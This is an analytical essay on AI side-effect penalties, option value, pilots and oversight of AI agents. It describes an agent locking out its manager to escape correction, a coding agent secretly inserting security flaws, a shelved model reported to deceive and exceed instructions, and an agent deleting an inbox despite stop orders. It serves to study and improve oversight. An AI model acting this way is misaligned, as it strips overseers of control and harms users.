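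Chance events are still a problem. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person when that would happen, but it shouldn't break the vase itself the rest of the time. It therefore needs to know what would have happened this time, not on average, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to calculate that outside a simulation.

### Where the weight comes from

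In most of their tests, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one that still let the agent complete its task. This makes the agent as cautious as the task allows, regardless of how likely people are to want something else later.

An option price leaves no such choice, because the weight depends on when the agent will learn the goal. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive it for an agent that has the same chance q of learning the true goal at every step. They compare this agent to an Uber driver with no passenger yet, who waits where many likely passengers are within reach. Until the goal arrives, the agent should maximise

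average reward(s) − q/(1 − q) × Σ pᵢ × (Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(s)),

where the average reward is the reward averaged over the possible goals. At each step the agent either learns the goal, with probability q, and can then collect what is still attainable, or it doesn't and collects the average reward. The weight is the ratio of those two probabilities. Later steps also count for less, by a factor of 1 − q each, because the agent may have learned the goal by then.

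When q is small, the penalty has a small weight, but it applies at every step. With γ at 0.99, the penalties for a permanent loss add up to about 91% of the loss if the goal takes 10 steps to arrive on average, 50% if it takes 100 steps, and 9% if it takes 1,000. If the goal never arrives, the penalty disappears and the agent maximises only the average reward, which still includes ordinary expected harm.

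An impact penalty with a fixed λ remains even after the manager has said that the database is for the sales team. The edit history is then of no use to anyone in the example, but deleting it still incurs a penalty of 10λ. There is good reason to keep the penalty even though it seems wasteful here, because the average reward protects only what the designers thought to include. If nobody is ever going to correct the agent, a penalty may be the only protection for everything else. The penalty is then insurance against a mistaken reward, which fits Turner and colleagues' 2019 suggestion that λ reflects how strongly the designer suspects a mistake.

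Designers can choose λ in other ways. Lindner and colleagues note that it can represent a limit on impact, because for some limits a suitable λ makes the agent behave as if it had to stay within them. They add that λ may also have to convert the penalty into the units of the reward. Overman and Bayati object that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose λ, and they adjust it to meet a target rate of harm instead. In one of their tests, a coding agent had secret instructions to put a security flaw into its most thorough solution about half the time. A 5% target reduced the share of tasks in which the system used flawed code from 55% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of tasks solved from 29% to 14%. A target like this reflects how much harm the designers will tolerate, not how much they expect to learn. A firm may still find it easier to set such a target than to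 estimate when its goals will change.

### Wrong probabilities

The main practical objection to an option price is that nobody knows the probabilities. Turner and colleagues (2022) accept that designers' uncertainty about the goal is itself hard to specify, but they consider existing penalties reasonably insensitive to it. They tested this by giving agents a new goal after ten steps and scoring each agent on the reward it had already collected for that goal plus the reward it could still attain.

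In the world where the agent can push a box into a corner, the penalty improved the score for 78% of 1,000 random goals. In the world where it can bump into a person, the penalty helped for only 49%, and the median difference was about zero. Turner and colleagues don't know why the results differ. One possible reason is that bumping into a person limits little else that an agent could do. In both worlds, the penalised agent did much better when the new goal was the designers' true goal, and only slightly worse when the new goal was the opposite of the true one. That supports using random goals when designers have little idea what they will want.

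A stronger defence of an impact penalty is that it might cover goals the designers never considered. If they hadn't thought of an audit, they would in effect have given it a probability of zero and seen no loss of option value in deleting the edit history. A set of random goals might include some that depend on the history. Carey similarly objected to relying on an agent's uncertainty because an agent can't allow for a possibility that its model excludes.

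But equal weights treat every goal on the list as equally likely and equally important, so they are not neutral. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant run by an agent that is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. The agent may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value. If so, designers who choose a list of goals are already judging what matters, and assigning probabilities to the goals at least makes those judgements explicit.

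### Gains in power

The best reason to penalise gains as well as losses is that an agent may gain by escaping control. Suppose locking the manager out of the database would let the agent work faster, without interruptions, and raise its attainable utility from 20 to 30 for each use. The absolute changes add up to 20, so the penalty discourages the lockout. The option cost is −10, so the option price encourages it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their 2022 paper and add that such an agent might go where people can't easily reach it.

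The model partly causes the problem by assuming that the agent receives its goal whatever it does. In reality, a locked-out manager can't tell the agent anything. The agent would then have to guess, prepare the database for the sales team and expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. That is less than 30 but still more than the 20 it expects if the manager stays in control. The manager's answer is worth only 2 to an agent that is already 90% sure, so correcting the model isn't enough to prevent the lockout.

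If the agent's figures were right, the lockout would be good for the firm too. But an agent with a mistaken reward could reach the same figures, and after the lockout nobody could correct it. A penalty on absolute change does not rely on those figures to decide whether more power for the agent is good.

This protection also discourages useful changes such as merging the duplicates. Turner and colleagues tried removing the absolute value, so that gains offset losses, and the agents behaved exactly as before in the tests with the box and the person. Neither test included an off-switch, so the result doesn't show that the absolute value is unnecessary. It may be better to use an option price for ordinary changes and penalise absolute change only when an action affects people's ability to correct the agent.

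### Whose possibilities count

In economics, an option is valuable to whoever will make the later decision. Attainable utility preservation instead measures what the agent can do. The difference doesn't matter if the agent will faithfully use its abilities for whatever people eventually choose, as Turner and colleagues assume in their 2022 model, but it matters in cases like the shared password.

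Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count other people's and agents' possibilities instead. In their basic setup, an agent finishes its task and others then act in the world it leaves behind. The agent's final reward includes

α × Σ P(V) × V(final state),

where each V is a possible measure of how well the others could do from there, P(V) is its probability and α is a "caring coefficient" that the designers choose. Apart from α, this has the same form as an option price, and it also counts gains. In their test world, agents share a toolshed and the only key to a factory. An agent that walked off with the key would keep its own access while shutting everyone else out, and this reward would count the others' loss.

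The paper also has a version that counts only losses and one that uses only the worst case. For the database, the version that counts only losses gives penalties of 9, 1 and 1, the same as the future-tasks method with a baseline. The worst-case version gives 10 for every change, because each one leaves somebody with a database worth only 10. It doesn't account for how likely each use is, so a very unlikely use could block a change that almost everybody wants.

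The argument for counting the agent's own possibilities is that they are easier to calculate than other people's. An agent can learn from experience what it is able to do, but to work out what other people could do, it also needs to know their goals and how they behave. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume the agent already has this information, in the form of probabilities. In practice, it is likely to be least reliable for people the designers have never met.

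### An experiment to separate the two

Many tests of impact penalties can't distinguish them from an option price, because pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck is bad by either measure. A better test would use pairs of small worlds that differ in only one respect. *Seen Is Set in Stone* offers a model for this. It uses 60 worlds small enough for a program to calculate the best action exactly, and runs each one under two rules that differ by one paragraph. It scores agents by regret, the chance of success they give up through their choices.

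Researchers could build worlds like the database example and compare three agents. One would subtract the option cost, one would use an attainable-utility penalty with λ tuned on separate worlds, and one would use the future-tasks method with a baseline. The score would be the reward up to the manager's announcement plus what is still attainable for the true use. Four variations would be informative:

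1. Swap the probabilities of the two uses. The option cost of deleting the phone numbers falls from 9 to 1 and that of deleting the history rises from 1 to 9, but the penalty doesn't change.
2. Tell the agents that the manager will never say what the database is for. If deleting the history saves 0.5, an agent using the option cost should delete it in this case and keep it otherwise.
3. Add an action that locks the manager out, and give some of the agents a mistaken reward.
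4. Give the agents wrong probabilities, and increase the error until the penalty does better.

Researchers could give the same worlds to language-model agents to test which measure better predicts their choices. They would first need to check that the models detect when an action removes an option. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read a harmful record in 56% of episodes, but in only 1% when every record carried a note that reading it could make some changes impossible. Without such a note, researchers might mistake a model's failure to detect the loss of an option for a choice to give it up.

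The fourth variation matters most for choosing between the measures. Suppose the agents face each of the three database changes separately, and each change saves 2. If the probability of an audit is 0.1, an agent using the option cost gains 11, while the best fixed λ gives 4. If the designers say 0.1 but the true probability is higher, the agent using the option cost still does better than any fixed λ until the true probability reaches about 0.47, more than four times their estimate. With larger losses or goals that nobody had listed, a much smaller error might be enough to make a penalty the better choice.

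## Whether knowledge comes from waiting or from use

The wholesaler had good reason to delay its agent's permission because news from other firms would reveal any flaw in the meantime. This is learning by waiting, since the news arrives whether or not the wholesaler uses the agent. But some flaws might show up only in the wholesaler's own orders. The firm would then have to learn by use, so the better choice would be to grant the permission without delay.

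In the 1980s, the economists A. M. Freeman and, separately, Miller and Lad pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's conclusion changes when the only way to get the information is to develop some of the land. Fisher and Hanemann agreed in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). They call this case dependent learning, because the knowledge depends on taking the irreversible step, and the original case independent learning. They think it is clear without algebra that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

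They doubted that learning through development was common. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether the rock holds enough oil to sell, but those wells resolve uncertainty about the benefits of development. Research usually resolves uncertainty about the environmental costs, and it doesn't require clearing the land. For example, researchers can study the medicinal properties of local plants. Research takes money and planning, so a planner who only waits may learn nothing.

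One permission can involve both kinds of learning. The wholesaler could test the agent on last year's orders to see whether it misreads quantities, but would probably have to use the agent to find out how suppliers behave once they know they are dealing with a machine.

### The permission with learning by use

The table shows the value of each choice in thousands of dollars, using the same figures as before. In a pilot, the agent places a tenth of the orders in the first period, and we assume for now that this is enough to reveal whether the agent is reliable.

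| Choice in period one | Learning by waiting | Learning by use |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 30 |
| Grant irrevocably | 60 | 60 |
| Grant, revocable at cost c | 110 − 0.2c | 110 − 0.2c |
| Pilot, irrevocable | 78 | 78 |
| Pilot, revocable for free | 83 | 83 |

Only the value of waiting depends on whether knowledge comes from waiting or from use, because a firm that uses the agent learns whether it is reliable or flawed in both cases. The pilot earns an expected 3 in the first period, a tenth of the 30 expected from giving the agent all the orders. The firm then gives all the orders to the agent if it is reliable, which adds an expected 80. If the firm can't take back the tenth of the orders used in the pilot, a flawed agent goes on losing 25 a period. The probability that the agent is flawed is 0.2, so this lowers the expected value by 5.

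Suppose the firm can't revoke anything it grants. If it learns by waiting, it should wait, though the pilot is only 2 behind. If it learns by use, the pilot is the best choice and waiting is the worst, 48 behind. A firm that doesn't know how it will learn therefore risks much less by running a pilot than by waiting.

If reversal is cheap, however, a full grant is better than a pilot. A full grant with free reversal is worth 110, compared with 83 for the pilot, because the pilot gives up nine-tenths of the first period's profit. If reversing a tenth of the permission costs a tenth as much as reversing all of it, the pilot becomes the better choice once full reversal costs more than 150.

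### How much a small trial reveals

Freeman assumed that any development at all would produce the information. Fisher and Hanemann reply that the right amount of development depends on an "information production function", meaning how much people learn from each amount. For the wholesaler, an irrevocable pilot that covers a share x of the orders and reveals a flaw with probability q is worth

30 + 30x + 50q − 50xq.

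The first 30 is the second-period profit the firm would expect if it learned nothing, and 30x is what the pilot earns. Finding a flaw in time saves the firm 50 on average, minus the loss on any part of the permission it can no longer withdraw.

| Chance that the pilot reveals a flaw | Value of a one-tenth pilot | Best size | Value at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, however small the pilot | 78 | as small as possible | almost 80 |
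| Square root of the share of orders | 47 | 66% | 64 |
| Equal to the share of orders | 38 | 80% | 62 |
| None unless the agent places every order | 33 | 100% | 60 |

Starting small is good advice only if small trials are informative. A pilot at one-tenth scale is better than a full, irrevocable grant of autonomy only if it would catch at least 60% of flawed agents.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use a function like the one in the second row. In their model, a developer can run a beta test by releasing a system to a limited number of users. Having more users raises the chance of learning something useful, but each additional user adds less. They describe Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a test.

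In the model, a developer tests on more people than a planner acting for society would, because it doesn't bear most of the harm to outsiders and is assumed to be more optimistic. If the chance of learning rises with the square root of the number of testers, the best number of testers is proportional to the square of the ratio between the value of the information and the cost of testing on one more person. A developer whose estimate of this ratio is twice the planner's will therefore test on four times as many people, unless it first reaches the number at which learning is certain.

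Taxing developers for expected harm would correct this only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would have reason to misreport it. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows release or requires a test on a limited number of users. If it requires a test, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it. This approach relies on the developer being able to withdraw the system after the test.

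### Adoption when time alone brings knowledge

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. Each industry in their model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will happen.

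If N is an industry's yearly output with the new technology and O its output with the old one, a planner should let the industry adopt when

N − O > p × h × s × [ O/(r − g) + (D − 1) × N/(r − G) ].

The left side is the gain from using the new technology this year. On the right, p is the current probability that the technology is harmful, h is the yearly rate at which a disaster strikes if it is, and s is the probability that the industry will be unable to switch back. The bracket is the present value of the loss to an industry that cannot switch back. Such an industry gives up the old output for good and suffers damage of D times the new output. The discount rate is r, and the old and new technologies grow at rates g and G.

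Suppose O is 100, N is 120, D is 3 and p is 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman set h at 5%, s at 0.5, r at 4% and g at 2%, and their lower figure for G is 2.6%. The bracket is then about 22,100, and the chance of incurring that loss is 0.2% a year. The expected loss is therefore about 44, while the gain is only 20, so the industry should wait. If p fell to 3%, the expected loss would be about 17 and the industry should adopt. If p stayed at 8% but s were 0.1, the expected loss would be about 9 and the industry should also adopt, so being able to switch back can replace many years of waiting.

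Faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly. In the example, raising the technology's growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% increases the loss in the bracket from about 22,100 to 125,000, because the damage grows as the technology does. Waiting a few years also gives up a smaller share of the benefit when growth is fast, because more of the benefit lies far in the future.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of harm and damage between one and five times output, depending on the industry. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. But faster growth speeds up adoption at first. Under their formula, the first industries switch after about 9 years with fast growth and 18 with slow growth. The fast-growth economy falls behind in adoption only after about 22 years.

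The paradox depends on damage growing as the technology improves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), if damage stays constant, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, and adoption is much quicker overall. The same is true of industries where the damage would be smaller than the output. They think many of the feared dangers of AI do grow with capability, which is plausible for cyberattacks but less obvious for an agent that deletes a database. The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are.

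### A tax on being unable to switch back

Firms will adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate the yearly tax that would correct this:

tax = p × h × s × (D − F)/(r − G) × N,

where F is the part of the damage the firm bears itself, also as a multiple of output. Suppose the damage to society is 4, the firm's share is 2 and the other figures are as in their illustration. The tax is then about 0.71 of the technology's quality level, which in this case equals the industry's yearly output. If the probability of being unable to switch back is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the tax is about 0.14.

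The tax puts a price on irreversibility. The model treats that probability as fixed, but if the tax depended on each firm's arrangements, a firm that kept its old system in working order could save tax worth more than half its yearly output. A regulator would have to check that the old system worked, much as PocketOS would have had to check its backups.

A single tax rate for all industries can't change the order in which they adopt the technology. That is a problem when the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example of disinformation on social media. They suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which industries with low potential damage may adopt freely while the others wait until a set date. They prove that some such sandbox always improves on having no regulation. Sandboxes are usually for running trials, but adoption in this one doesn't speed up learning,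 because in the model news arrives at the same rate however many industries adopt.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend that assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave the other case, where early adoption brings knowledge, to future work.

### Adoption when only use brings knowledge

Gans (2024) models that case in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. A planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if the AI is harmful, a larger damage d. If the AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share x that the planner adopts.

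Suppose b = 1, d = 4, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the probability p that the AI is harmful is 20%. If the planner can reverse adoption, each extra unit of early use brings an expected 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 immediately, plus 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54 from being able to stop a harmful system sooner. Both are positive, so the planner should adopt fully.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner can hold back only the part not yet adopted, and the total value is

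(x + γ)(b − pd) + γp(d − b) × x(1 − x).

The first term is what the planner would expect without learning. The second is the value of learning, which needs both a chance of discovering the harm, x, and some adoption left to prevent, 1 − x. The best first-period share is

x = ½ + (b − pd)/(2γp(d − b)) = 0.5 + 0.2/1.08 ≈ 0.69.

The formula in the January 2024 draft is meant to solve the objective above, but it gives 0.94 because of an algebra error. With the wholesaler's figures and no discounting, the correct formula gives 0.8, the same as the third row of the pilot table.

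Gans contrasts learning by use with "lab learning", in which tests find the harm without any adoption. The next table compares the two at harm probabilities of 20% and 28%, assuming the lab finds every harm. Without learning, a planner would adopt at 20% but not at 28%, since the break-even point is 25%.

| Source of knowledge | Probability of harm | Early adoption if reversible | Early adoption if irreversible |
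|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | all | all |
| None | 28% | none | none |
| Lab | 20% | all | none |
| Lab | 28% | none | none |
| Use | 20% | all | 69% |
| Use | 28% | all | 42% |

These figures agree with Gans's table of cases. Learning by use always strengthens the case for early adoption if the planner can reverse the adoption. If the planner can't, learning by use makes an optimist adopt later and a pessimist adopt sooner. Lab learning never makes anyone adopt sooner, and it delays an optimist facing an irreversible choice.

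Reversibility also raises the acceptable level of risk. When knowledge comes only from use, the planner should adopt if the probability of harm is below about 39% when adoption is reversible, but only if it is below about 29% when adoption is irreversible. (The draft's formula for the reversible case would give 61%, which is another error.) *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the summary in Economic Policy, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head", which is too strong for irreversible adoption, where an optimist should still hold back almost a third.

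The version published as Gans (2025) keeps the main conclusion that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. This fits poorly with the model, in which an experiment on 1% of users has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm. The recommendation makes sense if small trials are more likely to reveal harms than the model assumes, and for many harms they probably are.

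A short test could miss harms and benefits that depend on how people adapt. Gans gives the example of education, where AI may at first demotivate students by making assessment harder, but later give them new ways to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman also use education, as an example of irreversibility, because schools may be unable to give up language models even once it is clear that they harm learning. If both are right, education belongs in the bottom right of the table, and neither a ban nor immediate adoption by every school is the best policy.

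Gans also finds that when adoption is reversible and learning comes from use, preparing to repair harm can make it less urgent to learn about the harm, because the damage would be smaller. A firm with good backups, for example, has less reason to rush an agent into use just to find its flaws.

### Pilots that build skill

Companies also run pilots to learn how to use AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Deploying earns money immediately, but the installed system benefits from only part of the later improvement in AI models. A pilot earns nothing at first but makes the firm better at using whatever model it adopts later. A firm that waits can adopt the better model but has gained no skill.

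In Tewari's illustration, the firm expects AI models to be 1.8 times as good next period. If an installed system would capture 20% of the improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying −0.098. If it would capture 80%, deploying is the best choice, worth 0.358. The firm therefore has more reason to commit early if the system is modular, so that it can replace the model without rebuilding everything else. The pilot costs 0.12, but it would be worth running at any cost up to about 0.22, because the extra skill it builds raises the expected value of the later decision by that amount.

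Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and the figures are invented. A more important limitation is that the model assumes the pilot brings a known gain in skill and reveals nothing about harm. Tewari acknowledges that a real pilot may also show whether a use is viable. But a pilot can easily build skill without showing that. After six months, the wholesaler's buyers might be very good at working with the agent and still not know whether it has the flaw, because nothing in that time would have triggered it. The firm would then be tempted to treat their growing skill as evidence that the agent is safe.

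### GPT-6.1 Astra

In a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". In September 2026, however, OpenAI decided not to ship one model because of what it had already learned about it.

The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due for release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

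This is good evidence that developers can discover some serious harms before release, including an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions. It is weaker evidence about how many they discover, because problems found in testing may make the news, while those that every test misses stay unknown until users run into them. In Gans's example with irreversible adoption and a 20% probability of harm, waiting for tests is better than adopting at once only if the tests would catch more than 37% of harmful systems. One success is not enough to establish whether OpenAI's tests exceed that rate.

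Testing inside a company can also involve real use. Employees who give an unreleased agent access to their own files and accounts are exposed to its mistakes, and Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. But an internal trial is much easier to stop than a public release, and it still gives the developer some of the benefits of learning by use.

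### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has chosen to learn about medical AI by using it. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes a one-year pilot, begun in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists it as one of three new pilots, alongside prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The Utah Department of Commerce says that such programmes gather data on AI's real-world impact in a controlled setting over 12 months, and that taking part doesn't mean the state endorses the technology.

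*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes oversight that loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the true error rate were 3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing 100 correct prescriptions in a row. With 95% confidence, the state could therefore rule out error rates above about 3% if it saw no errors by the 100-patient threshold, and rates above about 0.6% if it saw none by the 500-patient threshold. One error among the 500 would raise that limit to about 0.9%. These figures assume that the physician notices every error and that later patients resemble the early ones. If the physician notices only half the errors, the limits double.

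An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for a cream that a patient can stop using, but it would still mean 60 errors among 10,000 patients. The pilot also provides very little evidence about rare, severe reactions. If one patient in 10,000 had such a reaction, there would be about a 95% chance that none of the first 500 did.

The first stage is the best feature of the design, because the state learns from real patients while a physician can still stop each mistake. The wholesaler could do the same by having its buyers check every order in the first period. If they caught every mistake, a reliable agent would earn 100 in each period and a flawed one would lose nothing, so the permission would be worth 160 minus the cost of checking. This is worth more than even a free undo as long as checking costs less than 50, because the undo can't recover the first period's losses.

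In the second stage, mistakes reach patients before anyone reviews them. The state is relying on mistakes being easy to reverse, which is reasonable for acne creams but less so for drugs that can do lasting damage within days. An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%. If all 250 are correct, that rules out error rates above about 1.2%. Counting each class separately is sensible, since a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) responds to a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot, signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board.

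### Publishing weights as the last stage

Publishing a model's weights is the one stage of release that a developer can't reverse. The developer also can't limit publication to a tenth of the public, since anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which removes most of the case for learning by use. In Gans's formula, the value of learning from irreversible adoption is proportional to x(1 − x), which is zero when x is 0 or 1. The developer may learn a great deal from publishing, but too late to change the decision to publish. Similarly, in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, irreversible release is a special case in which the future has no weight, so a trial has no informational value. What people learn from published weights can still help them defend against misuse and decide about the next model.

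The knowledge therefore has to come from earlier stages, which answer some questions much better than others. Use through an API shows what people try to do with a model and how often they succeed while the developer's safeguards are in place, but not what they could do after removing them. The developer can study that while it waits, by hiring testers to try removing the safeguards on its own computers. But a few dozen testers working for some weeks may miss what thousands of outsiders would find over several years, perhaps with tools that don't exist yet.

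Publishing a weaker model first is the closest thing to a one-tenth pilot. The developer can't recall it, but its worst possible harm is less serious, and other people's experiments with it may reveal how quickly safeguards fail. Developers should be careful about extending the results to a stronger model, because a harm that appears only above some level of capability won't show up in the weaker model, however long people use it.

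Publishing weights is irreversible, but it can still be right if the benefits are large and the expected harm is small, even when nobody will learn anything more. However, "we need to release it to find out" is a poor argument for publishing weights, though it can be a good one for opening an API.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful evidence about a given kind of harm would be a record of how people discovered each past case. An incident register could note whether a test, a restricted trial or public use first revealed the harm, and how much use had taken place by then. A small pilot would be enough if most harms of that kind had appeared among the first 1% of users, but it would falsely reassure people if the harms had appeared only once a system was widespread.

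Such a record would still not show whether tests could have found the harms that users found first. To check, a developer could give the old version of the model to a team that knows nothing about the later incidents. The share of those harms that the team finds would give an estimate of how much can be learned in the lab. The estimate would probably be too high, because test methods improve over time and the team might guess what it is looking for.

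Before release, two teams could test the same model separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if it found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about 5 unfound. The true number of unfound flaws is likely to be higher, since flaws that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other.

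The comparison would have to differ from one harm to another:

| Harm | Comparison that would help |
|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its instructions | Cases found in use against those an uninformed team finds in tests |
| An AI system prescribes the wrong drug | Error rate among new patients against the rate on past patients' records |
| Students learn less | Results over several years in schools that adopt at different dates, against short classroom trials |
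| People misuse published weights | What outsiders do with a weaker published model against what hired testers managed beforehand |

The comparison for schools has to begin while some schools still don't use AI. Once they all use it, nobody can collect the data, even if every school could still stop using it.

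## Whether people will use the power to undo

The wholesaler's free undo was worth 30, in thousands of dollars, because the firm was certain to use it if the agent turned out to be flawed. A real firm might miss the flaw, find that it can't stop the agent, or decide to put up with the losses. Let u be the probability that a firm with a flawed agent actually withdraws the permission after the first period. Granting the permission now, with a free undo, is then worth

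60 + 50u.

An early start is worth the 110 calculated earlier if u is 1, and 60, the value of an irrevocable grant, if u is 0. Waiting is worth 80, so starting early is better only if u is above 0.4. To undo the grant, the firm has to notice the trouble, be able to act, and choose to. If it gets through each of these steps 70% of the time, u is only about 0.34, and the firm should wait.

### What an overseer's mistakes cost

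A manager who approves the agent's orders in advance can make mistakes too. Suppose the manager gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the agent is reliable or flawed. Over one period, deferring to the manager is worth

0.8 × 100 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 250 × e = 80 − 130e.

Acting without asking is worth 30, which gives the limit noted earlier: asking is better only while e is below about 0.38. A single error rate is too crude, however, because people who supervise agents approve far too much and refuse fairly little. If m is the chance of approving a flawed agent and f the chance of refusing a reliable one, asking is worth

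80(1 − f) − 50m.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the violation only by knowing what went into the file. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens. The last column applies the volunteers' error rates to the wholesaler.

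| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 46 |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 50 |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 13% | 54 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 14% | 57 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Rearranging the same facts may also have helped, but the 95% interval for its effect on unsafe approvals runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 4. Even with the barest screen, asking is worth more than 30. But half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, which would keep most people alert, whereas nearly every request at work is safe.

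### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test closer to working conditions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

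In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the wholesaler's manager wrongly refuses a reliable agent 3% of the time and catches a flawed one 13.6% of the time, asking is worth 77.6 − 43.2 = 34.4, only 4.4 more than not asking. At the 5% catch rate, asking is worth 30.1, only 0.1 more than not asking.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be. Testers who click quickly also see more prompts, which could explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Still, the test has an advantage over approval rates because the planted command was certainly dangerous. Users approve 97% of prompts in ordinary work, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of commands is safe.

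It is hard to tell from observational studies whether people approve more of an AI's work out of habit or justified trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. That inference seems weak, because reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code improved, and all four of the main agents received updates during the study.

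Users also have practical reasons to stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports about agents and files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved users who had switched off the prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31 reports, including some of the 80, the prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

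The earlier comparison of gates and prices left out the cost of habit. It assumed that the reviewer catches every mistake, so asking before deleting the only copy of the customer records prevented an expected loss of $600. If the reviewer catches only 17% of mistakes, asking prevents $102 of that loss, and at 5% it prevents $30. Either amount still justifies spending $5 of the reviewer's time. But if needless prompts about confirmation emails cause the drop from 17% to 5%, they add $72 to the firm's expected loss from each request to delete the records.

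### When the order to stop doesn't work

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through her personal inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, it started wiping the inbox and carried on after she had twice ordered it to stop, in different words. She wrote in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* that she couldn't stop it from her phone. She had to run to the computer hosting it and kill the processes.

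Yue noticed the problem quickly and had no doubt about what to do, but she lacked the ability to act. The agent has to interpret a typed order, whereas killing its process doesn't depend on the agent. An off-switch therefore needs to work outside the agent and be within the user's reach. The user also needs enough time to use it. Yue had time to run because wiping an inbox takes a while, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

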